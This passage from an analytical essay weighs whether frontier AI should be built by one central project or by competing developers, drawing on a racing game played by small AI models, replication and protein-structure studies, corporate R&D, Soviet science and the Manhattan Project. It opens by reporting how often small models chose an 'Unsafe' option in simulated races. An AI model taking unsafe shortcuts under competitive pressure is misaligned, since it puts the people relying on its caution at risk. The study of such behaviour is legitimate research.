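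Another 180 races had three, four or five companies and used only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as companies were added, though there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies. Adding a company also changed the points on offer in each round and lengthened the prompt, so the races can't isolate the effect of an extra rival. The results are too weak to count against the equilibrium models in which more competitors make a race more dangerous.

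## Statistical studies of competition, independence and research quality

Working scientists compete for jobs, grants and reputations, rather than the few pounds at stake in an online racing game. Two large studies of biology seem to disagree about how this competition affects their work. One found that results are more reliable when separate teams have examined them, and the other found that competing to publish first makes results worse.

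### When teams share members

*Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) examines 51,292 published claims that a certain drug raises or lowers the activity of a certain gene in human tissue. It compares them with results from LINCS L1000, a US program in which robots exposed cells to thousands of substances and recorded how the genes responded. A claim counted as replicated if the robots found an effect in the same direction. About 50% of claims would match by chance, and 56% did. The rate rose to 60% for the 21,181 claims where the robots' results were consistent across different cells, doses and times.

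To study the teams behind the claims, Danchev and his co-authors used the 2,493 claims that several papers supported and on which the robots' results were consistent. They gave each claim a score for *social independence*. For every pair of papers on a claim, they divided the number of shared authors by the total number of different authors. Two papers with four authors each, two of whom worked on both, have an overlap of 2/6, or 0.33. The score is one minus the average overlap across all pairs. They scored the independence of methods and cited literature in the same way.

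They measured centralization with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. Here it measures how unequally the papers on a claim are spread among their authors. It is zero if everyone wrote the same number of papers, and rises when a few people appear on many papers and the rest on only one. A group can count as perfectly decentralized and still have zero social independence, as it would if the same five people wrote every paper on a claim together. A high Gini coefficient means that a few scientists dominate a topic, but not that anyone has authority over the others, as the director of a single AI project would.

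The odds of replication were about 6.3 times as high for the most socially independent claims as for the least. For example, if 40% of the least independent claims replicated, about 81% of the most independent would. Independence of methods was just as strongly associated with replication, and independence of cited literature slightly less so. The odds of replication were almost two-thirds lower for the most centralized claims than for the least centralized.

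These figures come from examining each factor alone, but the factors overlap because teams that share members also tend to use the same techniques and read the same papers. When Danchev and colleagues put all the factors into one model, centralization and the amount of published support accounted for most of the other effects, so the sixfold figure can't be attributed to using different people alone.

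Two papers on the same claim also agreed on the direction of the effect more often if they had at least one author in common (98.9% of the time) than if completely separate teams wrote them (88.9%). Yet the separate teams' claims matched the robots' results better. Scientists may be reluctant to publish a result that contradicts their own earlier work. In the researchers' model, a claim with many supporting papers from one centralized community was about as likely to replicate as a claim with only one supporting paper. If the safety teams in an AI project shared members and methods, their errors might be correlated in the same way, and their agreement might be worth little more than one team's opinion.

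### Cause or selection

The statistician Andrew Gelman accepted the correlation but questioned its cause. In the blog post *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?*, he suggested that outside laboratories may prefer to work on results that hold under many conditions. If so, independent teams would be drawn to claims that were already reliable.

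Evans replied that outsiders could hardly know in advance which claims were right. He thought it much more likely that laboratories held back results that contradicted their own. Danchev added that if outsiders had avoided some claims because the claims were unreliable, there should be conflicting papers about them, and he had found hardly any. But he agreed that the study showed an association and not a cause.

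Danchev's argument doesn't rule out that outsiders tried to reproduce a claim, failed, and published nothing. The only papers left would then come from the original group, all in agreement, and the claim would fail the robots' test. If this happened often, breaking up a research group might not improve its work. A claim that several separate teams had confirmed would still be more likely to be true than one that a single group had confirmed several times, and that is what matters to someone deciding whether to trust a safety test.

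In *Detecting signal from science*, Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans (2020) turned from claims about drugs to claims that one gene controls another. They used software to extract the claims from published papers and compared them with a different set of LINCS experiments, in which the robots made cells overexpress particular genes. The most reliable claims were those studied by many researchers from separate groups and institutions. Including institutions is useful because the earlier study treated two teams with the same employer as independent if they had no authors in common. That test would count rival teams inside a state AI project as independent even though they have the same boss.

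Belikov and his co-authors concluded that funders should spread money widely instead of channeling it into centralized consortia. Amaral's commentary, *A cautionary tale from the machine scientist*, went further and suggested a cap on the research funding that any one scientist can control. The evidence for such policies is weaker than it appears. Only a few dozen of the gene interactions had attracted four or more separate research communities. The follow-up used different robotic experiments from the first study, but they came from the same program. The two papers also shared two authors, an overlap of 0.5 by the first study's own measure.

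### The race to solve proteins

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biology, a field in which the first team to finish gets most of the credit. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, often by crystallizing the protein and firing X-rays at it. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on technical measures such as how fine a detail the data can show. These scores are unusually objective for science and do not depend on how famous the protein or the laboratory is.

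Hill and Stein could not see how much competition each team expected, so they estimated each protein's *potential*, meaning how often other scientists would cite its structure. They based the estimate on facts available before anyone solved the structure, such as the protein's type, its species and the number of earlier papers about it. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were about 60% more likely to be in a race between teams (roughly 10% instead of 6%). Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations worse in quality. If the quality scores follow a bell curve, the average high-potential structure was worse than about three-quarters of the low-potential ones.

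The quality gap might exist because important proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for the proteins' size and complexity reduced the gap by only about 10%. For a better test, Hill and Stein turned to *structural genomics* groups, which governments and other funders, including the US National Institutes of Health, set up to map a wide variety of proteins. Only 19% of these groups' structures in the sample appeared in a journal article, compared with 83% of other scientists' structures, so the groups had much less reason to worry about publishing first.

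For the proteins with the least potential, both groups did equally good work. As potential rose, quality fell in both groups, but much more steeply among the scientists who were competing to publish. The difference between the two slopes suggests that competition accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.7 standard deviations. Hill and Stein consider this a cautious estimate, because the structural genomics groups may have felt some competition too. Although they faced less competition, these groups deposited their structures more than a year sooner on average, probably in part because they aimed to release results quickly and rarely waited to write a paper.

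Structures from observed races were hardly any worse than the others, which fits poorly with the claim that competition lowers quality. Hill and Stein explain this by saying that scientists hurry when they fear a rival, whether or not the rival exists. They tried to get around this problem by comparing human proteins, which attract more competition because of their medical uses, with those of other species. They estimate that the extra competition made human structures about 0.2 standard deviations worse. The estimate depends on the assumption that human proteins aren't harder to solve in some way the researchers didn't measure.

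### What scientists do when they expect a rival

A survey experiment tested the effect of fearing a rival more directly. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine that they had preliminary results for a project. Some read that another team was almost certainly working on it too, and others that this was very unlikely. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. Their plans for checking the work differed much less. A score based on six precautions, such as repeating the key experiments and reviewing the computer code, was 3.4% lower for those who expected a rival.

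The researchers then extended the survey to other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology, and received 8,237 complete responses. Expecting a rival shortened the planned work in every field and reduced the planned checks in nearly all of them. Fewer than one in ten of the people they contacted replied. Some may have been unwilling to admit that they would cut corners, so the small drop in checks could be an underestimate. It could also mean that scientists under pressure shorten their work before they drop checks they see as essential, in which case a set list of required tests would only partly protect quality.

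In another question, structural biologists who imagined a result good enough for a top journal put the chance that a rival team existed at 72%, while those who imagined a more ordinary result put it at 57%. The archive showed actual races for only 6% to 10% of proteins. These estimates aren't fully comparable with the archive figures, because rivals who give up don't appear in the archive. Still, the gap suggests that scientists may often be racing against rivals who don't exist. AI companies that hide their progress could likewise lead one another to overestimate the competition, as the Soviet Union led its rivals to do when it exaggerated its missile arsenal.

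### The cost of repairs

Hill and Stein found that later researchers recovered about 75% of the lost quality when they produced new versions of the same structures. The first improved version took an average of 3.1 years to appear, and the best version took 4.1 years.

Repairs were expensive because a better structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment. Hill and Stein found between 19,000 and 55,000 repeat structures, depending on which repeats they counted. At about $120,000 each, these have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. Other assumptions about the cost of each structure widen the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The highest figures include repeats that brought no improvement, so racing probably didn't cause all of that spending. But even the lowest figure is more than the roughly $1 billion the United States spent on its main structural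 genomics program.

Scientists can wait four years for a better protein structure, but they could not try again after an AI catastrophe. For frontier AI, the quality of the first attempt therefore matters far more than the quality reached after years of repairs, so the damage from racing should count for more than it does in biology.

The comparison with AI is also loose because replication and the quality of protein structures are only proxies for safety. Biologists can measure a structure's resolution from the data or have a robot retest a claim about a drug, but nobody has a similar test for whether a very capable model is aligned. But a biologist who publishes a poor structure risks little more than embarrassment, while an AI developer could lose everything in a disaster it caused. The developer therefore has a reason to be careful that the biologist lacks, though in the models of racing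 it is often not enough.

### Independence without a race

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Danchev and colleagues measured how much the teams behind a claim overlapped, and Hill and Stein measured the effect of a large reward for finishing first. Teams can be independent of one another without racing. The structural genomics groups came close to this. They belonged to separate organizations in several countries, but their funders paid them to cover many proteins, and beating others to a famous one mattered less.

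The studies also describe different stages of research. Racing lowered the quality of the first version of a protein structure, while independent teams were most useful when they retested a claim that someone else had already made. The reward for being first discourages retesting, because confirming another team's result brings little credit. Although biology had many independent laboratories, 89% of the 51,292 drug-gene claims had only one supporting paper.

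Today's AI companies are in a similar position. They have separate owners and mostly separate staff, which should help them find one another's mistakes, but they also have strong reasons to be first and little reason to repeat a rival's safety tests. Merging them would remove the domestic race, but it would probably also increase the overlap between teams, as staff moved around one organization and adopted the same tools. Whether the merger improved safety would depend on which change mattered more. Neither study can settle this, because both cover fields with hundreds of laboratories and so provide little evidence about going from five developers to one.

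Structural biologists once limited racing between their teams without merging them. In the field's early days, a team that had crystallized a protein would announce it, and other teams would usually leave that protein alone, so the first team could take its time. The custom broke down as the field grew and the supply of unsolved structures shrank, and structural biologists now keep their projects secret. The custom was informal, and the field had no way to enforce it when teams were tempted to break it.

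An exclusive claim on frontier AI would give its holder enormous power, unlike an exclusive claim on a protein, which does little harm. Reducing the reward for finishing first may be a better model for AI. Some journals, including *eLife* and *PLOS Biology*, have promised not to penalize a paper because another team published similar findings shortly before. Hill and Stein suggest such policies as one way to reduce rushing, but they don't claim that science should have less competition overall, since competition also makes people work harder.

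### Research departments inside companies

Large companies must also decide how much to centralize research. In some, headquarters funds and directs it, while in others each division runs its own laboratory for its own products. Studies of these companies look at centralization within one organization, so they can't show whether rival companies should merge, but they do give some idea of how a merged project might work.

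Argyres and Silverman (2004), in *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge*, found that centralized research departments tend to produce inventions with a larger and broader effect on later technology. The evidence that they also drew on a wider range of earlier technologies was mixed. Arora, Belenzon and Rios (2011), in *The Organization of R&D in American Corporations*, studied 1,290 companies and found that centralized research was more scientific and broader in scope. But companies with decentralized research had faster sales growth and higher market values, despite producing fewer patents per dollar of research spending. A later study, *Make, Buy, Organize* (2014), found that decentralized companies relied more on outside knowledge. A single national AI project would have fewer outsiders to learn from.

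In *Organizational Change and the Dynamics of Innovation*, Argyres, Rios and Silverman (2019) examined why central laboratories have broader influence. They used 1990s surveys of how much of each company's research budget came from headquarters. When that share rose, inventors who had never worked together began to share patents, and the company's inventions then became broader. These new connections accounted for only about 13% to 18% of the link between central funding and broader inventions, and the study could not establish causation. Moving budgets back to the divisions did little to reverse these changes. If the same is true of AI, a government that merged several companies might not be able to restore their separate ways of working by splitting them up again.

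Those connections would let a good alignment method spread quickly through a merged project, but they would also create the overlap between teams that Danchev and colleagues linked to unreliable results. Studies of corporate research miss this danger because they mostly count patents and citations, which measure whether other inventors used an idea rather than whether it was sound.

Centralization also reduces duplication, which is normally an advantage. *The Organizational Structure of Development and Firm Innovation* (Yang, Criscuolo and Silverman, 2022) studies a large technology company, which it calls StarCo, that moved most of its product development from separate business units to one central unit in the mid-2000s. Few inventors changed location. After the move, teams duplicated one another's inventions less often, but a given invention was also less likely to reach a product. The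 researchers had expected the second result, because a design meant to serve every division may suit none of them very well. A central AI safety team could have the same trouble getting product teams to use its tools. Some of the duplication that StarCo eliminated would also be useful in safety research, where a second team that repeats the work may catch the first team's error.

*Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) is the corporate study closest to error correction. It examines companies' decisions to continue or abandon drug candidates, using 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Young companies that had never developed a successful drug were more likely than established ones to move a candidate from phase 1 to phase 2 trials, but their candidates were less likely to win approval. Guedj and Scharfstein think that managers with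 only one viable drug were reluctant to abandon it, while managers with several could drop a weak one and stay in business. The pattern was stronger among young companies with large cash reserves, which could afford to continue for longer.

An AI project that relied on one alignment method might find it just as hard to admit that the method had failed, and a generous government budget could make the problem worse. A project that pursued several methods would find it easier to drop a bad one. Dividing the research among separate companies doesn't guarantee this, because a company whose whole business depends on its next model is in much the same position as a company with a single drug.

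## Comparisons of national research systems

Some countries have directed their research centrally for a century or more, while others have let universities, companies or regional governments compete. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Christopher Freeman, Bengt-Åke Lundvall and Richard Nelson developed a field of study that compares *national innovation systems*, which are the companies, universities, government laboratories, funders and laws that together produce new technology in a country and help it spread.

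Researchers usually compare a few countries on measures such as research spending, patents and prizes, and use history to explain the differences. Freeman compared Japan with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. The Soviet Union spent about 4% of its income on research, against Japan's 2.5%. But Japanese companies paid for about two-thirds of their country's research, while Soviet enterprises paid for less than a tenth of theirs. More than 70% of Soviet research served the military and space programs. Freeman thought these differences helped explain why Japan's civilian industries advanced much faster.

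University patent counts can be misleading. *A National Systems View of University Development* (Lehrer, Nell and Gärber, 2007) cites figures showing that US universities filed 5,626 European biotechnology patents between 1994 and 2005, while German universities filed nine. But until 2002, German law let professors own their inventions personally, so their universities had little to file.

### Competing universities

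The sociologist Joseph Ben-David made the classic case for competition in *Scientific Productivity and Academic Organization in Nineteenth Century Medicine* (1960). He compared countries' discoveries in the medical sciences from 1800 to about 1925. France led in every decade until 1829, Germany from then until 1910, and the United States after that. Ben-David argued that Germany and the United States pulled ahead because their decentralized university systems made universities compete, while France and Britain lacked such systems. Competition pushed German and later American universities to recognize new specialties, build research facilities and train more scientists. These steps turned research into a regular career, though experts at the time often thought them premature or unnecessary.

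German universities competed because each German state had its own universities, even after unification in 1871. Professors moved often. According to Lehrer and his co-authors, 60% of those at Kiel left for a post elsewhere, as did 53% at Giessen. In 1907, Prussian officials complained that they could hardly hold new professors to a three-year minimum stay, because other states would pay the professors' moving costs. Competition also helped unpopular ideas survive. In the 1820s, the chemist Justus von Liebig began training doctoral students in a team laboratory at Giessen, a small university. Many academics opposed his methods until about 1848, but universities across Germany then copied them.

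Other evidence fits the theory less well. Ben-David, in *The Rise and Decline of France as a Scientific Centre*, cites a count of physics discoveries in five-year periods from 1771 to 1900. Germany led in all ten periods after 1850 but in only one of the 16 before that, although it was at least as politically divided in the earlier years. France did best in the decades around Napoleon's rule, when Paris dominated its science. Ben-David attributed this success to older habits of scientific work and argued that the new French schools never made research part of a professor's job. If he is right, decentralization helped only once universities had a good way of organizing research.

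Historians have also questioned how far French science declined. The chapter *France* (2020) in the *Cambridge History of Science* traces the usual themes of centralization and decline to complaints by French scientists, and describes the decline as "perceived". Scientists who wanted more money had a reason to overstate the problems.

German research was both state-led and distributed. State ministries chose the professors, and most university reforms came from above. From 1882 to 1907, a Prussian official named Althoff recruited scientists for the whole kingdom and gave each university a specialty, such as mathematics and physics at Göttingen. Lehrer and colleagues credit him with raising the quality of Prussian science, which pushed other states to hire on merit too. They doubt that his method could have lasted, because science was becoming too complex for a ministry to direct.

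Colleges can compete for a long time without producing much research, as they did in the United States. MacLeod and Urquiola (2020), in *Why Does the U.S. Have the Best Research Universities?*, report that the country had nine colleges in 1776 and that about 900 more opened before the Civil War. Most were small and poor, and they competed to offer families a nearby college of the right religious denomination. In 1802, Yale's president hired a chemistry teacher who knew almost no chemistry, partly because he was afraid to choose a foreigner. In the 1870s and 1880s, newcomers such as Cornell and Johns Hopkins finally showed that advanced, specialized teaching could attract students, and Harvard and Columbia reorganized in response. MacLeod and Urquiola counted how often the biographies of Nobel Prize winners mention each country's universities. By that measure, the US had passed every country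 except Germany by 1910, and Germany by 1920.

AI companies likewise compete on whatever their customers and investors reward. If customers and investors can't tell which models are safe, adding companies may do little for safety, just as adding colleges once did little for chemistry.

Lehrer and his co-authors argue that Germany later lost its lead partly because it made its universities more alike. Between 1957 and 2005, researchers at German universities won four Nobel Prizes and those at US universities won 189, although each country recently spent about 0.4% of national income on university research. The US is much larger, and the Nazis had driven out many of Germany's best scientists. But Germany's specialized institutes, such as the Max Planck Institutes, won 16 prizes in the same period, so the country could still produce excellent science, though much of it had moved out of the universities.

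Ben-David's explanation is hard to use as an argument for distributed AI, because competition helped medicine by making universities act before the experts thought they should. The same pressure could lead a company to train a dangerous model too early and cause a catastrophe, which is a much greater harm than the money a university wasted by opening a laboratory too early.

### Inventions under capitalism and socialism

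The Soviet Union centralized research far more than nineteenth-century France did. Schroeder recalls in *The Implementation and Integration of Innovations in Soviet-Type Economies* that Soviet spokesmen promised central planning would prevent mistakes and wasteful duplication in research. In *Innovation and Dynamism* (2010), the Hungarian economist János Kornai tested socialism's record against a list of revolutionary inventions. He concluded that capitalist countries had introduced every revolutionary new product for civilian use, and that socialist countries had introduced new military products at most.

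Kornai thought capitalism did better because anyone could try an idea without permission from above, many investors could pay for it, and success could make the inventor very rich. Most attempts failed, but the economy could absorb the losses. In a socialist country, an inventor needed the approval of superiors who gained little if the idea worked. Kornai gave the example of Marcell Jánosi, a Hungarian engineer who designed a small floppy disk in a hard case in the 1970s. His superiors never put it into mass production, and Western and Japanese companies later sold similar disks by the billion. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, socialism was a hierarchy and capitalism was a polyarchy, so socialism may have blocked more ideas, both good and dangerous.

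His division between civilian and military products slightly overstates capitalism's achievements. The internet grew out of a network that the US Defense Department funded, and governments paid for much of the early work on computers. A central authority can therefore start a revolution in technology, though the US government relied on universities and companies that it did not run.

The Soviet Union also had great successes. It tested an atomic bomb in 1949, launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person into orbit in 1961. Spies helped with the bomb, but not with the satellite. These projects got priority for money and talent, and their leaders could measure success against a foreign rival. They also had more internal competition than one might expect in a planned economy. Separate design bureaus proposed rival aircraft and missiles, and in 1955 the government opened a second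 nuclear weapons laboratory, partly to compete with the first. This competition could also be wasteful, as it was in the moon program.

A national frontier AI project would probably resemble Soviet rocketry more than Soviet consumer goods, since the government would give it priority over almost everything else. Kornai's evidence is therefore a poor reason to expect it to fail at building powerful systems.

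### How Lysenko's error survived

Trofim Lysenko was a Soviet agronomist who became famous in the late 1920s for chilling damp seed before planting it, which he said would increase harvests. He later denied that genes exist and claimed that plants could pass on traits acquired from their surroundings. If he had been right, breeders could have produced new varieties of wheat in two or three years instead of a decade. Stalin's forced collectivization had wrecked Soviet farming, and the government badly wanted to believe him.

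Much of the evidence for Lysenko's methods came from questionnaires that collective farms filled in. Few of the farms planted untreated seed for comparison, and a manager who reported failure risked an accusation of sabotage. Lysenko also rejected the use of statistics in biology, and when one of his schemes gave poor results, he announced another.

Soviet geneticists argued publicly with Lysenko through most of the 1930s. In 1940, the secret police arrested the most eminent of them, Nikolai Vavilov, who died in prison in 1943. Others kept working until August 1948, when Lysenko told a meeting of the agricultural academy, which he headed, that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Stalin had edited the text. Officials then dismissed geneticists, closed their laboratories and removed genetics from schools and universities.

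After 1948, Lysenko's doctrine could survive without good evidence because the Soviet state controlled nearly every job, journal and classroom in biology, leaving critics no other employer to turn to. Independent research continued abroad with visible results. American farmers were growing high-yielding hybrid corn, and in 1953 Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA. Lysenko's supporters dismissed genetics as capitalist science, and the independent groups abroad did not correct the mistake because nobody in charge had to listen to them.

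Lysenko's critics could speak more freely after Stalin died in 1953. A botanical journal published attacks on his work, and in 1955 about 300 scientists signed a letter to the party leadership opposing him. He lost the presidency of the agricultural academy in 1956, but Nikita Khrushchev, the new Soviet leader, admired him and let him return to the post in 1961.

The most effective opposition to Lysenko came from physicists. The government needed them for nuclear weapons, so they could take risks that biologists could not, and some gave geneticists jobs in their own institutes. In June 1964, Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, spoke against admitting one of Lysenko's allies to the Academy of Sciences, whose members then rejected the candidate in a secret ballot. The academy sent a commission to Lysenko's experimental farm only after Khrushchev fell from power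 that October. The commission found that Lysenko's celebrated results in breeding dairy cattle did not hold up. He lost his research institute in 1965.

Outside experts with some protection continued to criticize Lysenko, but they could not remove him while the country's leader protected him. To avoid a similar error, a national AI project would need critics whose jobs did not depend on its director. It would also need to require someone other than the director to act on their findings.

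Soviet physics largely escaped ideological interference. Party ideologists had prepared a campaign against relativity and quantum mechanics, but the government called it off in 1949. By one account, the leaders of the bomb project warned that they could not build a bomb without those theories. A bomb test has a clear result, while the results of a farm questionnaire are much easier to distort. Alignment research is more like the questionnaires because it has no equally clear test.

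### Copying IBM

By the late 1960s, Soviet institutes had designed many computers, some of them good. The BESM-6, which Sergei Lebedev's institute designed, performed about a million operations a second. But most of the machines couldn't run one another's programs, and software was scarce. IBM had dealt with the same problem in 1964 by announcing System/360, a family of large and small computers that could all run the same software.

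At the end of the decade, the Soviet government decided that it and its allies would build their own version of IBM's System/360. The choice was reasonable, because it would replace a jumble of incompatible machines with one standard and give users access to an enormous library of existing programs. East German engineers had already started copying the IBM design. Lebedev and several other leading designers objected that a country that copied would always be behind, and some of them preferred to work with the British company ICL.

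IBM announced its next family, System/370, in 1970, before the first Soviet copies reached customers. Soviet engineers then had to copy computers that IBM kept updating, often without IBM's documents or components of the same quality. The government wound down some domestic designs, including the Ural series, and their designers moved to other work. But factories went on making the BESM-6 into the 1980s, and Lebedev's institute developed the Elbrus computers, largely for the military. The country's poor electronics industry would have held back a domestic design too, so nobody can be sure that Lebedev's plan would have turned out better.

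Companies in capitalist countries also built machines compatible with IBM's, but their decisions did not bind anyone else. Digital Equipment Corporation, an American company, chose to build much smaller computers, and when these succeeded, Soviet planners copied them as well. Even if most companies in a market make the same mistake a ministry would, others can still try a different approach. That protection weakens if companies all use the same approach, as most frontier AI developers now do in training large language models.

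Computing is better evidence than genetics about central planning, because the government did not need terror to carry out its decision. In genetics, police and censors made it dangerous to argue at all. Computing specialists argued against copying IBM, lost, and mostly continued their careers. The harm came from applying that one decision to nearly the whole civilian industry.

Dictatorship doesn't fully explain Lysenko's success either, since other Communist governments treated genetics differently. In East Germany, the geneticist Hans Stubbe tested some of Lysenko's claims, found that they failed, and kept his institute working on genetics. China's Communist Party promoted Lysenko's doctrine in the early 1950s, but it allowed geneticists to resume their work after a conference in Qingdao in 1956, eight years before Khrushchev fell from power. Lysenko needed both a ruler who would punish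 his critics and a research system in which one decision could remove them all from their jobs.

A democratic government with a single AI project would have only the second of these. Its critics could go to the press, the courts or the legislature, though secrecy laws could stop them from revealing the evidence. They could also resign, but they would lose access to the systems they were worried about, because no other organization in the country would be doing frontier work. The Chernobyl disaster showed how dangerous it can be to keep known design flaws from a system's operators.

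### China's state direction and competing laboratories

China has a one-party government and a long tradition of industrial planning, so people often assume that its AI research is centralized. The government does direct much of what AI developers depend on. In 2024, it set up a semiconductor investment fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Since 2022, it has steered new data centers toward eight national hubs, several of them in the west, where land and electricity are cheaper. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 90% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2030.

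Competing companies build China's AI models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund founded by Liang Wenfeng, who paid for DeepSeek's research. Two of its rivals, Zhipu and MiniMax, raised money by listing shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Local governments also compete to attract companies by offering computing power and subsidies, much as German states once competed for chemists.

Chinese laboratories are also more open than their American rivals in some ways. Many release open-weight models and describe their methods, so others can look for faults in the work. In September 2025, *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model after outside scientists reviewed it. Publishing methods for outside review is closer to Polanyi's example of helpers working on one puzzle than anything the leading US companies now do.

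State pressure can still affect technical decisions. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company, instead of Nvidia's. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model. Soviet computer designers could not go back in this way. Chinese developers may have less choice in future. In the autumn of 2025, regulators told large companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, and Reuters reported that new state-funded data centers would have to use domestic chips.

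China also has something like a common rule. Since 2023, companies have had to assess and register generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public, and regulators had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. The required tests deal mainly with a model's output, including political content, discrimination and false information. They are not designed to show whether a model could escape human control. A Chinese government framework published in September 2025 discusses that danger but is not binding. The registration system shows that a government can put hundreds of separate services through one registration process, and officials could add checks for more dangerous abilities to that process.

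China's research is state-led in hardware and rules but distributed in the design of models. Prussia under Althoff had a similar mixture. Research could also become centralized without state direction if one private company bought or outlasted all its rivals. An argument against government control is therefore not necessarily an argument against a single project, and evidence of Soviet failure does not show that a government should leave AI companies unregulated.

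China's arrangement may not be stable, because its companies are independent only as far as the Communist Party allows. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a financial company, two days before trading was due to begin and shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized them. The government could probably merge China's AI laboratories much faster than a US president could merge American ones, and a US national project might give it a reason to do so.

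### Fewer inventions and fewer dangers

Almost all these comparisons measure invention. Ben-David counted discoveries and Kornai counted new products, and neither subtracted for the harm a product did. A country that scored badly on their measures might be safer as a result, at least if other countries invented no faster.

The Soviet record gives little support to the hope that centralizing research would slow dangerous technology. The Soviet Union struggled to make good personal computers, but by the mid-1980s it had about 40,000 nuclear warheads, more than any other country. Central planning held back work that Soviet leaders cared little about, whereas weapons were a priority. The leaders could have slowed their weapons programs at any time without the agreement of any company, but they did not because they were racing the United States.

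## Historical cases of centrally run projects

Official inquiries and historians have pieced together what happened inside several large, centrally run projects when someone noticed a danger, which counts of discoveries or warheads don't show. In each case it helps to ask who knew about the danger, whether they reached anyone with the power to act, and how the project's structure affected the outcome.

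### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, is the obvious model for a single AI project. Gibbons notes that in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". General Leslie Groves directed the original project for the US Army and relied on strict compartmentalization. Most workers at the factories in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know they were enriching uranium for a bomb.

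The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, described one result in a 1975 lecture. His colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge to check its safety and saw workers moving tanks of uranium solution. Their superiors knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and planned to store less than that in one place. But nobody had told them that water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount of enriched uranium in solution can start a chain reaction and release enough radiation to kill people nearby. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, sent Feynman to say that the laboratory could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there learned how the material behaved. The officer in charge agreed, and the engineers changed their plans.

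Feynman was speaking 30 years later and enjoyed a good story, so some details may be wrong. If he was right about the main points, the project already had the knowledge it needed, but its secrecy rules kept that knowledge from the people handling the uranium. They learned of the danger only because a physicist from one site happened to visit the other.

Los Alamos was more open internally. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes a weekly colloquium where scientists from every part of the laboratory heard about one another's work. Groves thought the colloquium was mainly useful for morale, but Feynman's experience suggests that sharing information also sped up the work. He recalled that a team of young technicians who ran the calculating machines had finished three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers were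 for. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they finished nine problems in three months.

The Manhattan Project's secrecy did not stop Soviet spies. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed on details of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of it. George Koval, another Soviet agent, worked at Oak Ridge as a radiation safety officer, which gave him access to much of the site. People who check a project's safety need broad access to it, which also makes their jobs useful to a spy. The project might have lost more secrets under looser rules, but its record gives little reason to expect that one heavily guarded project can keep its secrets from a determined rival state.

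### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen in the air and set the whole atmosphere on fire. His colleague Hans Bethe soon found that some of Teller's assumptions were wrong. Oppenheimer still took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

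Teller and others kept studying whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it, so the fire would go out. Their written analysis is dated August 1946, a year after the first three atomic explosions. Even then, they recommended more work because the argument was complicated and lacked experimental support.

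The project handled this danger well in some ways. An insider raised it, a skeptical colleague checked it, and the leaders heard about it within weeks. But secrecy prevented anyone outside the project from checking the calculations, and a few people accepted a risk, however small, on behalf of everyone on Earth.

Their successors got another calculation badly wrong. In March 1954 Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo, which its designers expected to release about as much energy as 6 million tons of TNT. It released the equivalent of 15 million tons. One form of lithium in the fuel contributed a great deal of energy, though the designers had assumed it would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The physicists of 1942 and 1954 had similar ability and worked in much the same way, so the fact that the atmosphere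 didn't catch fire is weak evidence that a closed group can be trusted with such a calculation.

### The plutonium crisis of 1944

Los Alamos had planned to use a gun design, in which conventional explosives fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another to start the chain reaction. As a backup, Oppenheimer had a small group working on implosion, which squeezes a ball of plutonium from all sides. In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor, whose atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples from a particle accelerator at Berkeley. In a gun bomb made with the reactor plutonium, the reaction would therefore begin too early and the bomb would fizzle.

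By July 1944, measurements had convinced the Manhattan Project's scientists that plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb. Production of enriched uranium was also far behind schedule, so the project had no workable design for a plutonium bomb and almost no uranium for the gun design. Oppenheimer reorganized the whole laboratory around implosion in two weeks. Lenfle quotes a letter in which he told Groves to close down the plutonium gun work so that it could be restarted within a month if the measurements turned out to be wrong. The implosion design worked in its first test, on July 16, 1945.

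The Manhattan Project's leaders rescued uranium enrichment by returning to a method they had rejected. They had treated the enrichment methods as competitors and dropped thermal diffusion at the start, but Philip Abelson had continued to develop it separately for the US Navy. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using Abelson's process to enrich uranium slightly before it went into the main plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. By April 1945 the project was running uranium through three methods in sequence.

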